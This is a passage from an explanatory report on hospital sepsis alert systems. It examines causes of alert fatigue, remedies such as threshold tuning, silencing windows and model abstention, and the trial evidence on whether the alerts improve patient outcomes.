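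Trainee doctors were more critical in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026). The survey, held in March 2022, covered a Pennsylvania teaching hospital whose alert used fixed rules, including the SIRS signs. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 78% found it unhelpful and 63% complained of excessive alerts and fatigue. Yet just over half of all respondents thought a well-designed tool could improve care, which suggests that they objected more to this alert than to alerts in general.

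Only 92 of the hospital's 673 trainees replied to the survey, and annoyed trainees may have been the most willing to reply. The survey included no senior doctors, so it cannot show whether experience changes how doctors respond to alerts. The TREWS study measured experience with the tool, which is different from seniority, and a senior doctor who is new to the system may respond less often than a junior colleague who used it recently.

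*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found that staff valued predictions when the available information was unclear and the patient's course was hard to foresee, and valued alerts that came with specific actions. ICU staff are less likely than staff elsewhere to learn anything new from an alert, but they care for many patients whose course is hard to foresee. They may therefore find most alerts useless but value a few of them highly.

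### Too much work or too little information

Researchers explain alert fatigue in two ways that lead to different predictions. One explanation is overload, in which staff have more work than they can do and alerts are among the tasks they drop. The other is learned discounting, in which staff stop taking alerts seriously after finding them mostly uninformative.

| Situation | Overload predicts | Learned discounting predicts |
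|---|---|---|
| A busy shift with few alerts | A weaker response | No change |
| A quiet shift after months of false alerts | A normal response | A weak response |
| A fourth alert for the same stable patient | A weaker response only if staff are busy | A weaker response even if staff have time |
| More accurate alerts, with no change in workload | Little change | A gradual recovery |

A hospital that mistakes disbelief in the alerts for overload, or the reverse, may choose the wrong remedy. Extra staff would help an overloaded unit but would do little for one where clinicians don't believe the alerts.

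The TREWS study provides the best test of whether clinicians respond late because they are overloaded or because they have learned to discount alerts, since it measured alerts and workload separately. A high number of recent alerts in a unit reduced the chance of a timely response, while a high number of new admissions in the previous three hours had no significant effect. Emergency clinicians, who also have heavy workloads, responded more than clinicians elsewhere. These results are evidence against general overload as the main explanation. They do not establish that clinicians have learned to discount alerts, however, because each alert is also a task, and a unit with many alerts has more to do. Admissions are also a crude measure of workload, because one unstable patient can occupy a nurse for a whole shift.

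Clinicians who had recently used TREWS responded to its alerts more often, so exposure alone does not cause alert fatigue. Clinicians learn to ignore unhelpful alerts, and they may also learn to trust useful ones. Alternatively, those who like such tools may both use them more and respond more, in which case experience made no difference.

Some evidence does favour overload. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians rejected more correct alerts in the evening and overnight because their workloads were heavier, and rejecting an alert may seem quicker than completing the documentation. The University of Michigan paused the alerts from Epic's model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported receiving too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources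 are short. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have identified people who really were very ill. The model may also have become less accurate with an unfamiliar disease, which would also have encouraged clinicians to discount its alerts.

The trainees' complaints fit learned discounting better. In Hijjawi and Ssentongo's survey, 67 respondents found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful and chose their reasons from a list. Three-quarters said the alert appeared for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% said it appeared for patients already under treatment. Two-thirds also chose the frequency of the alerts, which fits either explanation. These answers don't show which of the complaints changed the trainees' behaviour.

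### Repeated alerts for the same patient

Repeated alerts should help to separate the two explanations, because a repeat usually adds less information than the first alert. At the trainees' hospital, the pop-up returned each time a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria. Doctors could silence it for a while by recording why the patient did not need treatment, but the pop-up did not mention this, and 45% of those who knew about the alert did not know they could do it. A third of them had also heard from nurses that a patient had an alert.

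Repeat alerts can have very little value. Healthcare Innovation reports figures from the 2021 Michigan study of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. If staff assessed each patient only at the first alert, they would need to assess 15 patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. If they reassessed at every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, that number would rise to 109, partly because of the shorter time limit.

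Given these numbers, it would be reasonable for clinicians to discount alerts, but the numbers don't show that clinicians do. None of the studies described here tested this directly by following the same clinicians from a patient's first alert to the fourth and comparing their responses on busy and quiet shifts. The TREWS finding comes closest, but it is based on alert counts for a whole unit, which don't separate four alerts for one patient from one alert for each of four patients.

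### Why a low response rate does not prove fatigue

Dismissal means closing or ignoring an alert without recording a clinical reason. Hospitals can easily count dismissals, but a high count is weak evidence of alert fatigue because many alerts need no response.

The alert may be false, as most are. In the TREWS study, clinicians rejected about 17,600 alerts, and only about one in eight involved a patient who had sepsis by the researchers' criteria. The clinicians recorded a judgement each time, so these rejections were deliberate decisions, not dismissals in the sense used here. They would have looked like neglect if the system had recorded only whether someone closed the message.

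Other alerts come too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported a median warning time of 0 minutes for version 1 of Epic's model in two county emergency departments. Staff may also have acted before the alert appeared, as the trainees complained and the green icons at the Mayo Clinic indicated.

Suppose that 20 of 100 alerts concern patients with sepsis, and doctors are already treating 12 of those patients. Only the other eight alerts can lead to earlier treatment. If a team reviewed all 100 charts and responded only to those eight alerts, its response rate would be 8%. The rate would be the same if the team responded to eight alerts at random and closed the rest unread, but it would then miss, on average, about seven of the eight patients who needed help.

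The opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) states that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, and attributes this partly to alert fatigue. The same caution applies to this figure. The article cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), which compared six general scores for predicting death or transfer to intensive care at Yale New Haven Health. Epic's sepsis model was not among the six, and the main text gives no acknowledgement rate for any of them.

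Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven, told a webinar that Epic's model had sent more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13% of them, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). AgileMD sponsored the webinar, as Sepsis Alliance (2024) disclosed, and sells eCART, a competing score that Yale adopted. Johnson co-leads Yale's eCART programme, according to Sepsis Alliance's *AgileMD Sponsored Webinar*.

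The 13% figure may be accurate, but AgileMD does not explain what counted as an acknowledgement, who received the alerts or how many were repeats. It compares the 13% with a rate of over 90% for eCART, but that rate is the share of high scores after which nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were, so the two may measure different things. The 13% is best read as a hospital's unpublished count, presented at a competitor's event, and it does not show why staff left the other alerts unacknowledged.

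A better measure of harm is how often staff fail to respond to patients with untreated sepsis. In the TREWS study, 740 of these 3,775 patients were not evaluated within three hours. Clinicians also rejected the alert for 712 (29%) of the 2,463 patients who were evaluated in that time and later needed a substantial course of antibiotics. Some of these patients may have shown few signs of sepsis at the time, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake. To attribute such misses to alert fatigue, a hospital would have to show that they become more common as the same staff receive more alerts.

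## Which changes reduce alert fatigue, and what do they cost?

A hospital can halve its sepsis alerts by changing one setting, but fewer alerts do not necessarily reduce fatigue. Staff who have learned to discount alerts have little reason to take them more seriously unless a larger share prove useful. Most studies of the remedies count alerts without measuring how staff respond to those that remain. Each remedy can also remove or delay an alert for a patient who has sepsis.

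### Raising or tuning the threshold

Raising the alert threshold removes the alerts with the lowest scores, which are usually the least likely to be correct. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 ICU patients develop sepsis, and the unit raises its threshold from 30 to 40.

| | Threshold 30 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 75 | 60 |
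| Flagged patients without sepsis | 225 | 90 |
| PPV | 25% | 40% |
| Cases missed | 25 | 40 |

Raising the alert threshold from 30 to 40 halves the number of alerts, but the system misses 15 more sepsis cases, one for every nine false alerts removed. Doctors would recognise some of those 15 cases unaided. The higher threshold also delays alerts for other patients. If a woman's score passes 30 at 2 a.m. and 40 at 6 a.m., her alert arrives four hours later than it would have under the lower threshold.

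The higher threshold could still help patients overall if staff acted on a larger share of the remaining alerts. Suppose they acted on 60% of the correct alerts before the change, which is 45 patients. To reach 45 patients after the change, they would have to act on 75% of the remaining correct alerts. The unit could check whether they do by recording responses before and after the change.

One emergency department chose its alert threshold to limit fatigue, after false positives had led clinicians to disengage from an earlier rollout. According to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, the new threshold produced fewer false positives than the team had planned for, but sensitivity was 76%, below the 80% target.

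A threshold can produce few alerts and still be poorly chosen. The two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* used version 1 of the model at Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Only 4.9% of encounters had an alert, but among encounters with sepsis, 3,180 had no alert and 2,253 had at least one.

Hospitals can also set different thresholds for different units. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule-based alert in the paediatric ICU of the University of Michigan's children's hospital. The hospital first ran the rules in the background, then set the threshold at 28 points on the wards and 32 in the ICU. Doctors could adjust the vital-sign limits for a child whose readings they expected to be abnormal.

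Even so, routine care such as suctioning and breathing treatments caused 15% of the alerts in one three-month period and 12% in another. In one case, a respiratory therapist confirmed a heart rate of 531 in the record while a child was having chest physiotherapy with a mechanical vest. Raising the threshold is a poor way to deal with false readings, because it also suppresses alerts for children whose readings are real.

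Removing an unreliable rule may do less harm than raising the threshold for everyone. Amland, Burghart and Overhage (2019), in *Sepsis surveillance*, simulated several sets of alert rules on the records of 14,917 hospital patients and found that one criterion, a fall in systolic blood pressure, was overactive and unreliable. Before dropping such a rule, a hospital would need to check how many septic patients only that rule catches.

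### Silencing repeat alerts

A silencing window blocks further alerts about a patient for a set time after the first. With an eight-hour window, a patient whose score stays above the threshold all day generates three alerts instead of 96. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour window for version 2 of Epic's model and found substantially fewer alerts, but PPV stayed low and the number needed to evaluate stayed high. Silencing removes correct repeats along with false ones, so the remaining alerts are not much more likely to be correct.

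Some hospitals vary the window according to the nurse's answer. The table compares the paediatric ICU in Michigan with two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), which used COMPOSER. The introduction of COMPOSER was associated with fewer sepsis deaths (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*).

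| Setting | Response to the alert | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego emergency departments | No infection suspected | 8 hours |
| | Treatment or tests already in progress | 12 hours |
| | Will notify the doctor immediately | 12 hours |
| Michigan paediatric ICU | "I'm not the patient's nurse" | 5 minutes |
| | "I need more time" | 20 minutes |
| | Nurse's screen is negative | 6 hours |
| | Bedside huddle confirms sepsis | 48 hours |

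In Michigan, 54% of the 895 alerts in the first period and 51% of the 925 in the second were still repeats. The long windows began only after the nurse completed a seven-question screen. Until then the alert kept returning, so a nurse who was too busy to complete the screen received more alerts. After 15 minutes the system also began to notify the charge nurse.

In San Diego, a single answer started the long silencing window. The two departments received an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% without answering, and their responses stayed consistent over five months. These results are encouraging, but the study did not compare different windows, so it cannot show that silencing kept the nurses responsive.

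Silencing alerts is most dangerous for a patient whose condition changes during the silent period. If a San Diego nurse answers "no infection suspected" at 8 a.m. and the patient deteriorates at 10, the system sends nothing more until 4 p.m. Boussina and colleagues estimated that a typical 80-year-old man with sepsis received antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse had suspected no infection, and 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse had said she would notify the doctor. The silence may explain some of the difference, but the patients whom nurses judged free of infection probably also had less obvious sepsis.

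An ICU could end the silent period early if the score rises much further. This would protect patients who deteriorate quickly, but it would also produce some extra alerts.

### Stopping alerts once treatment has begun

Hospitals can also suppress alerts about patients doctors are already treating for sepsis. The San Diego system sent no alert if staff had started a sepsis bundle during the stay or had moved the patient to comfort care.

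The Michigan ICU's screen had no option for a child already under treatment. Of the 39 resident doctors and nurse practitioners who answered a survey there, 32 said the huddle usually came after the team had recognised sepsis and begun treatment. But 17 reported that huddles led to changes in care, so suppressing alerts for children already being treated would have had a downside. A late alert may still remind a team of a step it has missed.

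Suppression is riskier in an ICU than in an emergency department. A rule that blocks alerts for the rest of the stay does little harm when the stay lasts a few hours. But an ICU patient treated for pneumonia on her first day may develop a new infection from a catheter on her twelfth, and the same rule would block that alert. A rule triggered by any antibiotic would block alerts for many ICU patients from the start. A suppression period that expires, like Michigan's 48 hours, is safer for long stays, but it brings back some alerts about infections that doctors are already treating.

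### Graded urgency and a dedicated nurse

Sepsis Watch, the Duke model, grades patients by urgency and has a person screen the alerts. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital. The model updated each patient's risk every hour. A tablet application showed a black card for patients who already met the sepsis criteria, and a red, orange or yellow card for those at high, medium or low risk.

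Nurses from the rapid response team, which usually helps with deteriorating patients elsewhere in the hospital, watched the application remotely. When a black or red card appeared, the nurse reviewed the patient's chart and phoned the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse checked that staff ordered and completed each part of the treatment bundle.

This arrangement moves the work of assessing alerts from many doctors to a few nurses. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reported on the six-month pilot. On average, 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and 7 were at high risk, according to a summary in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. That is about 21 patients a day in a department with roughly 220 daily visits.

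Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The doctors said they were less likely to ignore a call from a person than a pop-up, and found calls less tiring. The nurses liked the colours and thought the model was accurate. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the programme, and the researchers did not measure response rates, so the study reports opinions about fatigue and does not show that it fell.

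The interviews also revealed several costs:

- **Interruption.** One doctor described every call as completely disruptive, and least helpful when it contained nothing new.
- **Delay.** Nurses sometimes waited for more results before calling about a high-risk patient. They also grouped calls together and avoided shift changes. If a doctor was busy with a resuscitation, contact could take an hour or two.
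- **Missed cases.** One doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.
- **Deference.** Nurses working remotely were reluctant to press a doctor who had seen the patient, and they could not explain why the model had given a particular score.

Duke later stopped requiring a call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. The change probably removed some of the least useful interruptions, but Sandhu and colleagues do not report its effect.

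Grading alerts by urgency can also leave medium-risk patients unnoticed. At Duke, an orange card marked a patient as medium risk but did not prompt a call. In an ICU, where most patients are severely ill, the high-risk group could be too large to help a nurse decide whom to see first.

Michigan's paediatric ICU instead had the bedside nurse screen the child after an alert. The system paged the doctor, and the team held a huddle, only if the screen scored at least 4 out of 10. In the first period, 895 alerts led to 503 completed screens, of which 40 were positive. In the second, 925 alerts led to 532 completed screens, of which 12 were positive. This approach interrupted doctors far less often but gave nurses hundreds of forms to complete. The counts do not show how many of the children with negative screens had sepsis.

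### Declining to score an unfamiliar patient

COMPOSER reduces alerts in a different way, by giving no score when a patient's data look too unlike the data on which its developers trained it. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe the method, called conformal prediction. It runs every hour:

1. **Weight the measurements by age.** The model multiplies a value measured *t* hours ago by 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²t/24))). A new value has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the value ages. The developers let the model learn α, which sets the speed of the fall, separately for each measurement. If α is 1, a day-old value has a weight of about 0.54.
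2. **Compress the data.** A neural network turns the weighted measurements into a shorter list of numbers that represents the patient at that hour.
3. **Compare the patient with past cases.** The developers stored two reference sets of such lists, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. They selected the examples according to how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted the outcome.
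4. **Measure how unusual she is.** The software calculates how closely her list resembles the others in each set, using the cosine of the angle between two lists. It then works out a *p*-value, which is the share of reference examples at least as unusual as she is.
5. **Score or abstain.** If the *p*-value is above 0.05 for either set, the model calculates her sepsis risk. If it is 0.05 or lower for both, the model labels her "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

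Suppose each reference set contains 1,000 examples. If 30 of the septic examples and 20 of the non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, her *p*-values are 0.03 and 0.02, so she is indeterminate. If 200 of the septic examples were at least as unusual, her *p*-value for that set would be 0.20 and she would receive a score. An indeterminate patient differs from a borderline one because her data are unfamiliar and her risk could be high or low.

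COMPOSER was tested on past records from ICUs and emergency departments at UCSD and Emory. In Emory's ICUs it produced 0.043 false alerts per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a full 20-bed unit, that is about one false alert an hour instead of six. In UCSD's ICUs it produced 78% fewer false alerts than Epic's model.

However, the share of alerts that were correct (PPV) hardly changed. In Emory's ICUs, it was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. If the researchers counted alerts in the same way for both measures, correct alerts must have fallen almost as sharply as false ones. Many of the lost alerts may have been repeats, because COMPOSER still flagged 91% of the septic patients at least once. A nurse would receive far fewer alerts, but about three in four would still be false. Abstention alone also cannot explain the reduction, because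 COMPOSER weighted measurements by their age and the simpler network did not.

COMPOSER rarely missed a septic patient entirely by abstaining. Across the study's six patient groups, it abstained in every hour that counted as septic for a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis. But this figure does not measure delay. In the ICU groups, the model abstained in 12% to 14% of septic hours, and an alert due in one of those hours would come later or not at all.

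### What to do with an indeterminate patient

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They propose, but did not test, sorting these patients by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that staff could, for example, order the missing laboratory tests.

It is safest to assume that an "indeterminate" result means the software has not screened the patient. Staff should continue their usual checks for sepsis and not be reassured by the lack of an alert. If important results are missing or implausible, they can repeat the measurement. If the data are complete but unusual, as they might be with an artificial heart pump, more tests may not help the model, and the team has to rely on its own assessment.

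Sending a message about every indeterminate patient would bring back alert fatigue. In the ICU groups, COMPOSER abstained in about a quarter of the hours without sepsis, or for around five patients at any time in a 20-bed unit. Showing a label and the reason for it in the patient list, without sending a message, would create less work. Without any label, a nurse could easily mistake an indeterminate patient for a low-risk one, because neither triggers an alert.

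### Reading the notes before sending an alert

A later version of COMPOSER uses a large language model to check uncertain cases. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) built it for the two San Diego emergency departments and describe it in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. This version scores risk from 0 to 1. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert, and a score below 0.5 does not. For scores in between, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever, a positive blood culture or fluid in the lungs.

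A separate calculator then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure, pancreatitis and a blood clot in the lung. It uses Bayes' rule, multiplying how common each condition is by how often patients with it show each sign. The system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

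From May to mid-June 2024, the researchers ran the system on live data from 754 emergency visits, 139 of them with sepsis.

| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alerts per patient per hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

Unlike silencing, this method greatly increased the share of alerts that were correct, with no measured loss of sensitivity. But the scoring was lenient. The researchers counted a success if severe sepsis ranked among the top five conditions for a patient with sepsis, and counted a false alert only if severe sepsis ranked first for a patient without it. In real use, an alert could go out whenever sepsis ranked in the top five, so nurses would probably see more false alerts than the table shows.

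The study also included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at some point, so it left out septic patients whose scores stayed low. The 70.8% figure therefore overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the system would catch. Patients with uncertain scores may have to wait for an alert until someone starts writing a note.

Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the false positives and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Many of these alerts might therefore have been useful, though outside reviewers would have provided stronger evidence.

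No nurse or doctor saw an alert during the pilot, so it cannot show whether better alerts restore trust. It also left out patients who had already received antibiotics, which would exclude a large share of ICU patients. Clinicians often write at length about possible infections in ICU notes, so the language model might find signs of sepsis in nearly every note.

### What clinicians ask for

*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, six of them nurses and the rest doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They wanted an accurate alert that showed trends, explained its prediction and led to a specific action. They disliked messages that blocked their work. One nurse wanted the alert to appear once and, once someone had responded, not reappear for a while.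 Several clinicians thought the alert would be most useful to novices or to staff who rarely treat sepsis.

The alert they discussed was hypothetical, and all 15 had less than ten years of hospital experience. Their wishes may also conflict. An unobtrusive alert is easy to overlook, as happened with the Mayo Clinic's silent icon, although clinicians at Johns Hopkins answered most of the silent TREWS alerts.

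There is only suggestive evidence that designing alerts around clinicians' wishes changes how they respond. UCSD surveyed nurses and revised COMPOSER's alert with their help before launch, and nurses then answered about 94% of the alerts. TREWS also met one of these wishes by explaining its predictions. Neither study compared its design with another, so the design may not be the reason for the high response rates.

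The number of alerts probably doesn't fully explain alert fatigue. Michigan's 147 paediatric ICU nurses received an average of about two sepsis alerts each per month, close to San Diego's 1.65, yet Sears and colleagues identified the volume of alerts as one of the main barriers. These averages hide how unevenly alerts fall on individual nurses, but each alert also took more work in Michigan, where nurses had to complete seven questions and were reminded every few minutes until they did. San Diego nurses could deal with an alert by choosing one answer.

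## Do patients do better when staff have the alerts?

Alerts can get antibiotics to emergency patients sooner, but the evidence that they save lives is weak. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign patients or wards to have visible alerts. Without random assignment, patients whose alerts lead staff to act may differ from the rest in ways that affect survival.

### A flag and a pharmacist in Cleveland

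MetroHealth tested version 1 of Epic's model in its main emergency department from August to December 2019. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared 285 patients whose alerts staff could see with 313 whose alerts the software recorded silently. The last digit of the patient's ID number decided the group. A visible alert put a flag on the department's tracking board and notified a pharmacist. The table combines these results with figures from *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a 2021 talk by the lead researcher, Tarabichi. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alert had no effect.

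| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert hidden | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Died within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% | 0.077 |
| Returned to hospital within 28 days | 24.6% | 30.7% | 0.096 |

The trial was too small to show whether the alert prevents deaths. Seventeen patients died in one group and 31 in the other, which is compatible with the alert doing anything from lowering the death rate by about 8 percentage points to raising it slightly.

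Faster antibiotics probably explain little of the gain in days out of hospital. Patients treated sooner spent more days out of hospital, but the correlation was only 0.18. The median time saved was about 40 minutes, which is small compared with the delays of several hours that earlier studies linked to harm. The extra days may be due to other changes in care, or partly to chance.

The trial also tested the alert and the pharmacist together. With the alert visible, doctors ordered antibiotics a median of 0.6 hours after it instead of 1.4, and patients received them 0.4 hours after the order instead of 0.7. The pharmacist probably accounts for much of the shorter wait between order and treatment, so a hospital that installs the same software without involving a pharmacist may gain less.

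The same staff treated both groups, so doctors may have become more watchful for sepsis in all patients, which would hide some of the alerts' benefit. But pharmacists may also have prepared flagged patients' antibiotics first and kept unflagged patients waiting, which would exaggerate the benefit.

### Two more trials in emergency departments

A trial in one Thai emergency department found a smaller effect on timing. In *Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, Kijpaisalratana and Saoraya randomised clusters of patients instead of individuals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, the analysis covered 256 patients with sepsis in the alert group and 318 in the control group. The alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%,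 and within three hours from 89.0% to 94.5%. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46.

Most patients in this department would have received antibiotics within an hour even without the alert, so there was little delay for it to remove. It may have mainly helped the small group who would otherwise have waited more than three hours. The share of patients who waited that long fell from 11.0% to 5.5%.

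A trial in four paediatric emergency departments found no benefit from sepsis alerts. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* tested models that predicted septic shock from a child's records at arrival and again after two hours. The main outcome was whether a child received both antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of a clinician suspecting sepsis. The rates in the two groups were 39.0% and 38.9%, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The alert also made no material difference to the time to antibiotics or the number of children who went into shock.

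A much larger trial, SEPTIC, could show who should receive the alert, because it has separate prompts for nurses and for the clinicians who prescribe treatment. Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* lists 25,668 emergency patients who met the SIRS criteria, in four randomised groups.

### SCREEN: 60,055 patients on Saudi wards

SCREEN, the largest of these trials, is the only one to report a statistically significant reduction in deaths. It ran at five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Its alert used a fixed rule, qSOFA, which requires two of three signs: fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and an altered mental state.

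*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards began with the alert hidden. Every two months, five more wards, chosen at random, switched to a visible alert, until all had it. The bedside nurse and the doctor each had to acknowledge each visible alert.

The table shows the main results from 43 wards, as reported in an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews. *Clostridioides difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

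| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert hidden | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Needed drugs to support blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Risk 14% lower |
| Acquired a multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds 12% lower |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher |
| Started dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
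| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |

Before adjustment, death rates were almost the same with the alert visible as with it hidden. The adjustment matters because, in a stepped-wedge trial, most patients with visible alerts arrive later than most patients without them. In SCREEN, the later patients were also sicker. Covid-19 was present on admission in 11.8% of patients with the alert visible and 5.2% with it hidden, and 22.7% and 15.8% had weakened immune systems. The researchers' statistical model in effect estimated that about 3.7% of the later patients would have died without the alert.

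The researchers had planned the adjustment in advance, and a stepped-wedge trial requires one. But the result depends on how well the adjustment accounted for a pandemic that changed from month to month. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate for this reason.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The trial's estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients comes to about 140 deaths. Compared with the control group's rates, about 330 more patients with a visible alert received fluids within 12 hours, and about 370 more received new antibiotics during their stay. Even if these were all different patients, the extra treatment would have had to save one in five of them to prevent 140 deaths. Closer observation and earlier treatment of other patients may have helped, but the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

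None of these trials tested alerts for patients already in intensive care. At MetroHealth, more than a third of the patients went on to the ICU, but their alerts came about an hour after they reached the emergency department. The benefit is probably smaller in an ICU than in an emergency department with slow treatment, because ICUs usually have less delay to remove, but this is an inference.

### Prompt and late responses to TREWS

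The best-known mortality figure for a sepsis alert comes from a study of TREWS at five hospitals. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Hadweh and colleagues report that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours.

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared a prompt response with a late response or none. It cannot show how many patients would have died if TREWS had never been installed, or how many would die if it was unavailable for a day.

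Patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed may also have had better prospects from the start. To confirm an alert, a clinician had to agree that the patient had sepsis, and clinicians were less likely to agree when the patient lacked typical signs or was severely ill overall. Such patients may be more likely to die however quickly staff respond.

To see how this could create a difference, suppose that 12% of patients with clear signs die, compared with 20% of those with unclear signs, whether or not staff respond promptly.

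| | Prompt confirmation | Late or no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with clear signs | 70% | 30% |
| Patients with unclear signs | 30% | 70% |
| Overall mortality | 14.4% | 17.6% |

The prompt group has a mortality 3.2 points lower, although speed saved nobody.

To reduce this bias, the researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, such as how convincing the infection looked at the bedside. Clinicians also responded later at night and when their unit had many alerts, and care may be worse at those times for other reasons, such as staffing. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians responded faster to the patients who looked closest to death.

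Antibiotic timing probably explains only part of the 3.3 points. Hadweh and colleagues cite a median saving of 1.85 hours. On a generous reading of the German ICU study described earlier, each hour of delay adds 0.42 points to mortality, so that saving would account for about 0.8 points. Some of the rest might come from fluids, surgery and closer observation, and some from unmeasured differences between the patients.

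Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, rated the analysis in this study at high risk of bias. They found inconsistent evidence of better patient outcomes across the 11 studies of emergency department systems in their review.

### Before and after COMPOSER

Boussina and colleagues compared 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two San Diego emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards, a relative fall of 17%. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* also reports that the share of patients who received the full treatment bundle rose by 5 percentage points.

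Unlike the TREWS study, this one compared care with the alert to care without it. But other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the result, including the mix of patients, staffing, Covid-19 and other efforts to improve sepsis care. Tarabichi raises a similar objection to before-and-after studies in general. Staff may work differently when they know someone is watching, and recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, perhaps partly because hospitals diagnose milder cases.

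Counting more mild cases could by itself produce a fall of this size. If a drop of 1.9 points is a 17% drop, mortality started at about 11%. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis and 112 die. After it installs an alert, doctors order more cultures and antibiotics, and another 200 patients with mild infections meet the definition of sepsis. If all 200 survive, mortality falls to 9.3% even though the same 112 patients died. There is no evidence that this happened in San Diego, but a hospital that reports only the death rate among patients with sepsis cannot rule it out. It should also report the number of such patients and the total number of deaths.

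The bundle figures are another reason for caution. An extra 5 patients in every 100 received the full bundle, and it would have had to save more than a third of those extra patients to account for the whole fall in deaths. Faster treatment may also have saved some patients who did not receive the full bundle.

Other before-and-after studies have found no improvement even in treatment times. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* (Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues, 2022) found that patients in a Bangkok emergency department did not get antibiotics faster after the department adopted a new screening score.

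A hospital that cannot run a trial could compare patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. If the threshold is 35, patients who score 34 and 36 are much alike, so a sharp difference in their care probably comes from the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* describes a study that used this method for a general deterioration alert followed by a nurse–doctor huddle. Near the threshold, the alert lowered the share of patients who needed an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points. The method doesn't measure the effect on patients with much higher scores, who may have the most to gain.

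### What the FDA cleared in 2026

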